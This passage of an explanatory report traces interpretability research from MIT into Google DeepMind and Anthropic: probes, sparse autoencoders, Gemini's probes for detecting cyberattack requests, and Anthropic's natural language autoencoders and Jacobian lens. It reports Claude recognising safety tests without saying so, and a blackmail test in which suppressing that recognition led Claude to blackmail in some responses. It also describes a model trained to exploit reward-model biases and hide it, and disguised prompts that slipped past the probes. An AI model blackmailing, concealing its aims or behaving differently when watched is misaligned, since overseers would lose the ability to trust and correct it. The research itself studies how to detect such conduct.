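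| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the smaller model, the mass-mean direction had a far larger effect than the logistic regression direction, although the two probes classified about equally well. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much its direction affects the model.

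In the last row, a direction that separates likely from unlikely text also made the smaller model accept many false translations, even though the probe it came from does not reliably distinguish true statements from false ones. This may be because likelihood and truth have a correlation of 0.95 in the plain Spanish translations used for the test. So an intervention can show that a direction affects the answer without showing that the direction represents what the researcher thinks it does. The experiment also could not separate truth from common belief, since all the statements were uncontroversial.

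*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy model to suggest how a truth direction could arise. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false. In such data, knowing whether a text has been accurate so far helps predict the rest. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true statements from false ones linearly.

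The mass-mean probe is still in use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) includes mass-mean directions among ten probes for detecting whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Another of the probes uses a pair of contrasting prompts from Anthropic. The old objection to probing, that a model may not use the information a probe reads, is also still current. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses SAEs to separate what a probe reads from what drives the model's behaviour.

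### Putting sparse autoencoders to work

Two of the MIT group's papers on SAEs came out in 2024. Anish Mudide led one on reducing the compute needed to train them. In the other, Engels, Logan Riggs and Tegmark studied what they called the dark matter of SAEs, the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. Like most SAE researchers at the time, both teams assumed the method was worth improving.

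Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Researchers usually judged an SAE by how accurately it rebuilt activations, because nobody knows which concepts a model uses. The team argued that if SAEs find those concepts, they should help with a practical task that is hard to fake, and chose probing as that task.

They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or a sentence was grammatical. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, with SAEs from Gemma Scope. For each question, the team picked the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five methods that used the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on the main directions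 of variation, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network.

The comparison simulates a researcher who must choose among several methods. The team picked whichever method did best on a validation set, then scored it on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options, and called the approach a "quiver of arrows", with each method an arrow. This avoids the common mistake of trying dozens of SAEs and reporting the best test score, which will probably turn up a winner by luck.

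With plenty of clean data, the researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would have fallen slightly. That was no great surprise, because simple methods do well when data is plentiful. SAEs should help most when it is scarce or flawed, since a few meaningful concepts are harder to overfit than thousands of raw numbers. So the team made the task harder in four ways:

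| Condition | What the team changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Unequal classes | Between 5% and 95% "yes" examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain over logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | Eight test sets with, for example, translated text | SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression |

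One example shows why the SAE probes performed poorly when the inputs changed. A latent that responded to the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 at identifying English sentences containing it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On French translations, it scored 0.64. The latent had seemed to represent the concept of a living room, but it mostly responded to the English words.

The team also looked for something that only SAEs could do. One latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, but its output conflicted with many of the labels in CoLA, a standard test of grammar. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences contradicted 25% of the labels. Another latent exposed a flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, in which the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. The team later found the same problems with ordinary logistic regression, so neither finding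 required an SAE. But on the mislabelled CoLA sentences, the single grammar latent matched the language models' verdicts more often than logistic regression did.

Researchers at Anthropic, led by Trenton Bricken, had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. They had used a single dataset and combined latents from every token in a prompt, while most of the new experiments used only the last token. When Kantamneni and Engels's team also combined tokens, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But that comparison was unfair, because the rival probes still saw only one token. The team therefore built a better rival, now called an *attention probe*. It learns one direction, q, for deciding which tokens matter and another, v, for scoring them:

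score = Σⱼ wⱼ (v·xⱼ), where wⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·xᵢ)

The weights wⱼ add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average over the tokens. The SAEs' share of wins fell to 8.7% when the comparison included attention probes.

Kantamneni and colleagues showed that SAEs had no general advantage in probing, a task where there was good reason to expect one. They did not conclude that SAEs were useless. Probing is only one use for SAEs, and they did not test how well SAEs reveal things nobody has labelled. Better SAEs might also change the result, although eight designs released over about 14 months showed no statistically significant improvement.

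Kantamneni and Engels, both at MIT, co-led the work. Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind and Tegmark advised them, and Nanda, also of Google DeepMind, was the main senior author. They did the project through MATS. Company researchers helped shape it from the beginning, so it was not an MIT finding that Google later adopted.

### Watching what people ask Gemini

The team built the attention probe only as a fair comparison for SAEs, but it also proved useful on its own. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) credit Kantamneni and his co-authors with introducing it, and they used it as a starting point for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks.

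A company can ask a second language model to check every prompt, but that may double its costs. A probe is much cheaper because it uses activations that Gemini has to compute anyway. Attacks are hard to detect because legitimate security work looks a lot like them. Someone who asks how a famous data breach happened is probably a student or a professional, and Google did not want to block them.

Probes that worked on short prompts failed badly on long ones, and Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens, enough for several whole software projects. Consider a probe that averages its scores over all tokens and flags a prompt if the average is above zero. If a 100-token prompt contains ten suspicious tokens that each score 10, and the other 90 score −1, the average is 0.1 and the probe flags the prompt. If the same ten tokens are in a million-token prompt, the average is almost exactly −1 and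 the probe misses them. An attention probe can give suspicious tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of harmless ones can still outweigh them.

Training on long prompts fixes most of this, but it cost 22 times as much, because the activations did not fit in the memory of Google's chips. The team looked instead for designs that they could train on short prompts and use on long ones. One, MultiMax, replaces the average with a maximum:

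score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the activation of token j after a small neural network has processed it, and each of several heads h has its own direction vₕ. Harmless tokens cannot dilute the highest score, however long the prompt is, but a longer prompt gives more chances for one of them to score highly by accident. The team selected a compromise for further tests, which takes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

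They also gave the attention probe to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it had produced designs similar to MultiMax.

| Method | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, disguised | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, simple average | 0.5% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
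| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.88% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 1.34% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 7.76% | 0.4% | 44.78% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe | 1.23% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 1.72% | 4.76% | 27.61% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker | 0.7% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

The weighted error covers nine kinds of test data. It counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, since almost all real prompts are harmless. The selected probe reduced missed attacks on long prompts from 87.88% to 3.03%, even though its training data contained no long prompts.

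Another of the new probes from Kramár and colleagues performed nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a weighted error of 2.50% compared with 2.04%. They write that it outperformed every language model they tested, but these figures, which are their own, contradict that. The probe's main advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

Combining the probe with a language model worked best. The probe handles the clear cases alone, and the language model checks only prompts with intermediate scores. When Flash checked 8% of the prompts, the combination had a lower error than either method alone. One such combination beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainties are wide, though, and many of the differences between the leading methods may be due to chance.

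None of the methods was secure against a determined attacker. The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories. The paper also covers only users' prompts, not Gemini's responses.

Google used these findings when it put probes into public versions of Gemini. This is the clearest practical result of anything Tegmark's students worked on, but the design has many sources. The rolling average came from a 2025 paper by Alex McKenzie and colleagues. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic had already combined probes with language models and proposed another way to handle long inputs. Kramár made the first findings with MultiMax, and Arthur Conmy proposed the project. Engels ran the AlphaEvolve experiments and wrote the first draft. He had also run the multi-token experiments in the SAE study, so he probably knew the attention probe as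 well as anyone. But Nanda advised on both projects, so Google DeepMind would have known about the attention probe even if Engels had gone elsewhere.

The Gemini probes also differ from the ones that found a map of the world inside Llama. They are no longer strictly linear, since a small neural network processes the activations first. They came out of interpretability research, but they don't explain much about Gemini, and nobody needs to understand the direction they use as long as the probes catch attacks.

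### Two companies reconsider

By then, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had deliberately made that trade-off in the pragmatic vision that Nanda and Engels co-wrote in 2025. The team promised to choose problems where its skills gave it an advantage. The company also set up an Applied Interpretability subteam to use models' internals to make them safer in production, as the job advertisement *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is Hiring for Applied* explained.

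The change closely matches the SAE study's argument that interpretability methods should be tested on real tasks against strong alternatives. The study came out months earlier and may well have contributed. But Nanda was a senior figure in both, so it is hard to know how much credit his MIT co-authors deserve for the change.

After announcing its new direction, the team still released Gemma Scope 2, a large set of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models. (A transcoder uses a learned dictionary to predict a layer's output from its input.) An SAE may be a poor detector of a known problem but still a good way to explore an unfamiliar model, and once a company has trained a set, outside researchers can use it without paying for the training.

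Detecting deception is harder than detecting cyberattacks. A researcher can usually judge from a prompt whether it asks for an attack, but has to know what a model believes to label its statement as a lie. Lewis Smith and others on the team have studied detectors that would recognise strategic deception without seeing it in the model's behaviour. A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is only a small step towards such a detector, and Marks and Tegmark explicitly excluded deception from their definition of truth.

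In November 2026, Anthropic researchers went back to an older unit of analysis, the neuron, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If that holds widely, researchers may be able to read many neurons directly, without first training an SAE. In a 2023 study of single neurons, Gurnee and his colleagues found early-layer neurons that responded to many unrelated phrases. The two findings can both be true, because a neuron could respond to dozens of phrases across a large body of text but represent only one of them in any given sentence.

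Lindsey's priorities for Anthropic's interpretability team, set out in December 2026, were also practical. One reason he gave was that alignment training often generalises poorly, with attempts to shape Claude's character changing its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A team with that problem needs to know what training changed inside the model, which a detector for one known kind of bad prompt would not show. The two companies therefore agree that interpretability should be useful soon, but they have invested in different tools. Anthropic has also trained models to describe activations in ordinary language, work in which Kantamneni had a leading part.

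### A model that does not think in words

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), Engels's most prominent paper of that year, examined a new kind of Google model before similar ones become more powerful. It used neither probes nor SAEs as its main tool.

Most language models write one token at a time, and many reason in text before they answer. People and other models can read that reasoning for signs of trouble. DiffusionGemma instead starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes along the current tokens and a set of vectors that nobody can read directly, so it could do a lot of thinking that doesn't appear in the text.

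The team calculated the longest chain of computation between two points that a person can read. The upper estimate for DiffusionGemma was 608,016 steps, 28.6 times the 21,235 for the ordinary Gemma 4 model of the same size. If people could read what DiffusionGemma passes between revisions, its estimate would fall to 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's figure.

The team tested whether the vectors could be turned into words. Each vector is a weighted mixture of the vectors for possible tokens. When the team kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, DiffusionGemma did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% worked too. In 800 conversations, most of the tokens above that threshold matched the final token, were similar to it, or matched a nearby one. The vectors mainly carried guesses about the answer, and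 the model's reasoning was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4's.

Reading the guesses is easier than explaining how the model reaches them. Every token can change at every revision, so the end of an answer can influence its beginning. Engels and colleagues found early signs of such out-of-order reasoning. They also warned that the reassuring result depends on how Google built and trained this model, and that a successor could be much harder to read.

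A follow-up, *Does DiffusionGemma Do Latent Reasoning*, strengthened the main finding. The model still performed well when only the single most likely token was kept at each position, although there were rare exceptions.

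## Reading what a model does not say: two Anthropic methods of 2026

Engels and his colleagues could turn DiffusionGemma's hidden vectors into words because each vector was already a weighted mixture of token vectors. Activations in the middle of an ordinary language model can't be read this way. In 2026, Anthropic researchers published two methods for putting them into words, and someone who had worked with Tegmark at MIT had a leading role in each. Subhash Kantamneni was one of three joint first authors on natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in a few short paragraphs. Wes Gurnee led the development of the Jacobian lens, which lists single words that an activation makes the model more likely to output, immediately or later.

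### From numbers to text and back

With an SAE, someone has to work out what each dictionary item means. Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025, answer questions about an activation in plain English, but researchers can train them only on questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a method without either limitation.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, and each starts as a copy of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt activation, training reduces

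error = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the copy. The team reported this as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − error / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If the average squared distance between activations and h̄ is 0.5, and between the copies and the originals is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that returned h̄ for every description would score 0.

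Training has two stages because a copy of the model that hasn't been trained on activations writes nonsense when given one in place of a word. In the first stage, the team gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages that broke off at random points and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the guesses. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

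The second stage uses reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions from which the reconstructor can accurately rebuild the activation. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. By the end of training, the FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8.

This process does not directly reward true or even readable descriptions, so the two parts could develop a private code. In some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The team checked the finished NLAs for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor probably relied on the descriptions' meaning.

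### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model replied entirely in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. This made them suspect faulty training data, and they found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

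This is probably the best evidence for the method, because the descriptions led the researchers to something outside the model that they could check. In another case, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that answer. A separate method for tracing the effects of SAE features supported this.

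The audit also looked for signs that Claude recognised tests without saying so. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. In one test, Claude learns that the engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude did not blackmail the engineer or mention a test, but one description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

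To measure this, the team took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any of their descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a rate of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding, where Claude never mentioned any suspicion. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and below 1% in real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found rates above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, Claude never voiced a suspicion.

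Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, so the team tested whether they changed as expected. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise. Pushing the activations towards or away from a direction that represents being tested also raised or lowered the rate. The rates are therefore useful for comparing one test with another, but 16% is not an estimate of how often Claude thinks it is being tested, because counting a response if any of 50 tokens qualifies is an arbitrary rule. In the blackmail test, this rule gave a lower rate than Claude's own statements did, because the randomly chosen tokens often missed the short passage in which it voiced its suspicion.

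### The auditing game

The team also tested NLAs on a model whose hidden behavior was already known. Anthropic researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to the study, reward models gave such recipes higher scores.

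AI agents had to find out why the model behaved oddly. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as the one about chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

The NLA was a large improvement, but it still failed in at least 85% of attempts. It was also unnecessary when agents could search only the early training documents, because they found the Oxford study almost immediately. Success also depended on the layer, as NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but never the idea of reward-model bias. Since the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, its weights already contained the invented study, and some of its descriptions may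 have come from that knowledge rather than from the activation it was reading. Such descriptions would still help an auditor, but they would be weaker evidence about what the model was computing at that moment.

### How many of the descriptions are true?

NLA descriptions often contain invented details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

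A team in MATS's summer 2026 cohort raised a more serious objection. They tested how much the descriptions depend on the guesses that Claude supplies in the first stage of training. They used Anthropic's published code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One NLA started from ordinary guesses, and another started from guesses in which Claude was told to make every statement false. A newer Claude model then judged whether the finished NLAs' statements were true of the text.

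| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the first stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements after the first stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Although 99.3% of its statements were implausible, the NLA that started from false guesses rebuilt activations almost as well as the ordinary one. The ordinary NLA's statements also became less truthful as its FVE improved.

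One likely reason is that most of the score comes from a small part of the description. Even when Claude was making things up, it nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An NLA that started from only the last paragraph of Claude's guesses, which described the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67. False statements could also carry information if they vary consistently with the text. If an NLA always called recipes "naval history", the reconstructor could learn that the phrase stands for recipes. Anthropic's paraphrasing test would not detect this, because a paraphrase of "naval history" is still about naval history.

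The experiment undermines the idea that a description must be good if it allows a good reconstruction. It is less damaging to the findings about Opus 4.6, because the MATS team used a much smaller model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's own Qwen run. The team also estimated that 64% of the claims Anthropic's Opus NLA made about themes were plausible, compared with 28% for named things and 24% for details. In Anthropic's runs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The discovery of the faulty training data does not depend on the FVE. The rates of unspoken suspicion are more open to doubt because they rest on the descriptions themselves, but they changed with the prompts in ways that would be hard to explain if the descriptions were arbitrary.

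The same team found that training removes some kinds of nonsense. When they ended each of Claude's guesses with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

Another limitation is the amount of compute required. The second stage for a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

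### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is much cheaper. It builds on an older method, the *logit lens*, which treats an activation from the middle of a model as if it came from the last layer. At the end of a transformer, a matrix W turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same steps to an earlier activation h:

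softmax(W·norm(h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. This works well in late layers. Earlier layers may represent the same information along different directions, and there the logit lens often returns fragments of words.

The method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* adds a matrix J to correct for this:

softmax(W·norm(J·h))

A Jacobian is a matrix of sensitivities. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final activation when one number of the earlier activation changes slightly. The researchers calculated it for the effect of each position in a text on the same position and all later ones, then averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts:

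J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

Averaging over prompts keeps the model's general tendency to produce a word, which a single prompt would mix with effects specific to that text. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves its input unchanged.

Suppose activations have two numbers and the vocabulary has two words. W uses the first number as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "eight". For h = (0, 2), the logit lens scores "spider" 0 and "eight" 2. But if later layers on average swap the two numbers, J·h = (2, 0). If we ignore the rescaling, the Jacobian lens then gives "spider" a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or about 88%.

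In one test, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word has its own direction in the activation space, given by a row of W·J, so the researchers could measure how much of the activation lay along "spider" and how much along "ant". When they exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

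A third method, the *tuned lens*, also uses a matrix for each layer, but researchers train it to predict the model's final output, and it tends to show the answer without the steps before it. For one prompt whose answer was "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model. The Jacobian lens is worse than the other two at predicting the next token, which suits its purpose of finding the intermediate steps.

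### Is there a workspace inside Claude?

Gurnee and colleagues went further, drawing on global workspace theory from neuroscience. The theory holds that most of the brain's work takes place in separate processes outside awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that many of those processes can read. The researchers argued that the representations their lens finds function in Claude much like this shared space. They took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

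They called these representations the *J-space*. It consists of sums of a few of the lens's word directions, usually no more than 25, and accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activations. To test whether this small part has a special role, the team built representations of concepts without using the lens and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They then swapped one concept for another using each part separately, in two tasks. Claude had to name an item it had chosen, such as a sport, and to answer questions with an unstated middle step, like the one about spiders.

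| Share of swaps that worked | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own word directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For naming, a swap counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs, and for two-step questions, if the new answer ranked first. The naming result is not very surprising, since the researchers chose the directions for their effect on what the model says. The two-step questions are stronger evidence, because the J-space part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variation in the representation but had most of the effect on the answer.

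A shared workspace should also let many processes use the same information. The team replaced "France" with "China" in the activations for questions about capitals, languages and continents, and the answers changed to match. But across 16 kinds of question, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 cases at normal strength and 101 at double strength. They nearly always worked for facts about countries, but never worked at normal strength for relations between numbers. Either Claude handles small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

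The most interesting test of the workspace claim used line breaks, the subject of Gurnee's 2025 paper. When Claude continued a passage with a fixed line width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no character count appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared throughout the prompt. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65 but had no effect on where it broke lines. Claude therefore seems to represent the count in two forms, only one of which it can report.

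Removing the strongest J-space directions at every position also affected some tasks much more than others. Claude could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about facts, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped less when it wrote out its working, perhaps because it could then use the written steps in place of the workspace.

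The researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet predict whether a new task will use the workspace. They call tasks that a model can still do after the workspace is removed "automatic", and suggest that this could even serve as a definition of the word for language models. That would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the workspace true by definition. The individual results do not depend on the theory, but the theory would be more convincing if it predicted the outcome for tasks that nobody had tried.

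### Safety uses and their limits

In the blackmail test, the lens showed "leverage" and fragments resembling "blackmail" as Sonnet 4.5 read about the affair, before it had written anything. It also showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional", the share of responses in which the model said it suspected a test fell from 71% to 3%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 responses, up from none of 180. Recognising the test was therefore one reason for its good behaviour, although in most cases it still refused on ethical grounds.

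The lens also hinted at the hidden aim of a model trained, like the one in the auditing game, to exploit reward-model biases. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top words even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a normal model, and the logit lens showed neither word. However, the researchers knew which words to count, and an auditor who didn't would have to notice these two in a list of 25.

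An AI auditor with the Jacobian lens did about as well as one with an NLA on four of six Opus 4.6 transcripts that the NLA team had already analysed. On the other two, the auditor with the lens failed to confirm some of the NLA's findings. One was that Claude represented the user as Russian before reaching the word "vodka", where the lens showed no specifically Russian words. The NLA may have detected something that the lens missed, or it may have overstated what was there. The scoring could not show which explanation was right because it treated the NLA's findings as correct.

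The team also used the workspace idea to train a model. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles and trained it only on the reflections. It was more honest in later tests, even though nobody asked it to reflect. On a test in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the invention as real. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. These results are some of the best evidence that the lens finds representations that matter, because the researchers predicted the improvement from the theory.

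Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching the J-space would be enough to catch a dangerous model. Bad behaviour could become so well practised that it bypasses the workspace, as line breaking does. The lens can only name concepts that are single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black". It also lists words without showing how they relate, so a list with "user", "deceive" and "Claude" would not show who was deceiving whom. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and in roughly the first third of the layers nearly all are noise.

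### Outside views

Anthropic invited comments from specialists and published them together in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the version of workspace theory that inspired much of the work, so they were well placed to judge the comparison, but they also had an interest in its success.

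In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". In their theory, a conscious machine would need to make information available throughout the system and to monitor itself. They think the J-space meets the first condition and see early signs of the second.

Their main reservation concerned *ignition*, the process in the brain by which a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either enters the workspace fully or fades away. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown this in Claude. Anthropic then added an experiment in which it fed the model a blend of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model, the activations settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accepted this as progress. They also doubted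 that a workspace with 25 active concepts was as limited as a human one, which holds three or four. In further tests, Claude's workspace could hold only about six unrelated words across all layers, and one or two in any single layer.

Claude differs from the human brain in other ways. The brain sustains a thought through loops of activity, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of events. The two neuroscientists advise caution in comparing it with a human mind.

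Neel Nanda provided a more direct check by replicating some of the findings on an open model. He mentored Gurnee at MATS, but he works for a competitor and used a different model, so his replication makes it less likely that the results are specific to Claude or to Anthropic's tools.

### What came from MIT

Gurnee and Kantamneni did not bring either method with them from MIT. Fraser-Taliente devised the first NLA as an Anthropic fellow. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023, and Slava Chalnev independently built one at about the same time as Anthropic. Gurnee and Lindsey's Jacobian lens combines the logit lens and the tuned lens with an idea from Evan Hernandez and colleagues, who had used averaged Jacobians to study how models recall facts.

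The researchers read and test representations in ways that resemble earlier MIT work. To measure a single word with the Jacobian lens, a researcher multiplies the activation by that word's direction and adds up the results, as Gurnee and Tegmark did to read a latitude from Llama. They learned their direction from labelled places, whereas the lens calculates its direction from the activation's average effect on the output. This partly answers the objection that a probe may read information the model never uses. The swaps of "spider" for "ant" also closely resemble the experiment in which Engels, Gurnee and others moved Monday to another position on a circle. But many groups now use such interventions, so Gurnee's use of them alone does not show that he learned them at MIT.

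Kantamneni's link is more specific. At MIT he had argued that researchers should judge SAEs by how well they perform on practical tasks against strong alternatives, and the NLA team compared its method with SAEs in an auditing game. But Anthropic researchers had designed that game and already used it to test SAEs, so the company had a similar standard of its own.

Much of the rest depended on Anthropic's data and budget. An outsider could have noticed that Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, but could not have searched its training data for the cause. A university group also could not have afforded to train two copies of a frontier model to describe activations. The Jacobian lens needs far fewer resources. With as few as ten prompts, it beat the logit and tuned lenses at finding unstated steps, and Anthropic has released the code. Outsiders can also try the other method on versions of Llama and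 Gemma through Neuronpedia's public demonstration, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

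## What the case says about universities as a training ground

Tegmark's group gave its students a choice of problems, time to work on them, a supervisor, freedom to publish and criticise, and a qualification to show employers. Companies and short fellowships now offer most of these, often sooner and sometimes with better-connected mentors. Time is the hardest to find elsewhere, because few companies would give a beginner four years to follow one idea and fellowships are too short.

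### Time to choose a problem

Michaud's doctorate under Tegmark took four years, while the autumn 2026 fellowship at MATS lasts ten weeks and a fellowship at Anthropic lasts four months. Anthropic's researchers pitch ideas to the fellows, who choose one and develop it with its mentor, so the fellows choose mostly among questions the company already wants answered. It would be hard to start a project like the quanta theory on those terms, and even harder to finish it.

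Experienced researchers can get more freedom from a company. Thomas Fel, who worked on the Goodfire-led 2026 study of curved features, joined the company from Harvard's Kempner Institute. In an interview with Lang (2026), *A Beautiful Puzzle*, he said that Goodfire would let him continue his own research for at least three years. He also wanted to learn from particular people there and thought he could make a difference at a small company. By then he had a doctorate and almost two years as a research fellow, so Goodfire could judge him on his past research.

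Near the end of his doctorate, Michaud discussed the same choice in ajcwebdev's podcast episode *AI in Academia with Eric Michaud*. Companies have far more computing power, but academic freedom can lead to inventive theory. He ended up at Astera, which is neither a company nor a university.

### Supervision, references and credentials

In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. He found that technical organisations lacked senior people who could supervise others, even when they had money to hire, so they looked for recruits who needed little supervision. A professor who trains five students is doing training that these organisations want but have no time for, and they don't pay for it.

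The interviewees trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague they knew, more than degrees, interviews or papers. They gave little weight to academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". By that standard, a letter from Tegmark may have counted for less at Google DeepMind than the months Engels had spent working with its researchers. He did that work through MATS while at MIT, so he had the company's attention while the university still gave him time for research.

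Teichman presented his findings as impressions rather than counts. MATS chose the organisations and benefits from one of the conclusions, that fellowships are a crucial route into jobs. But the interviewees also criticised fellowships, saying three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

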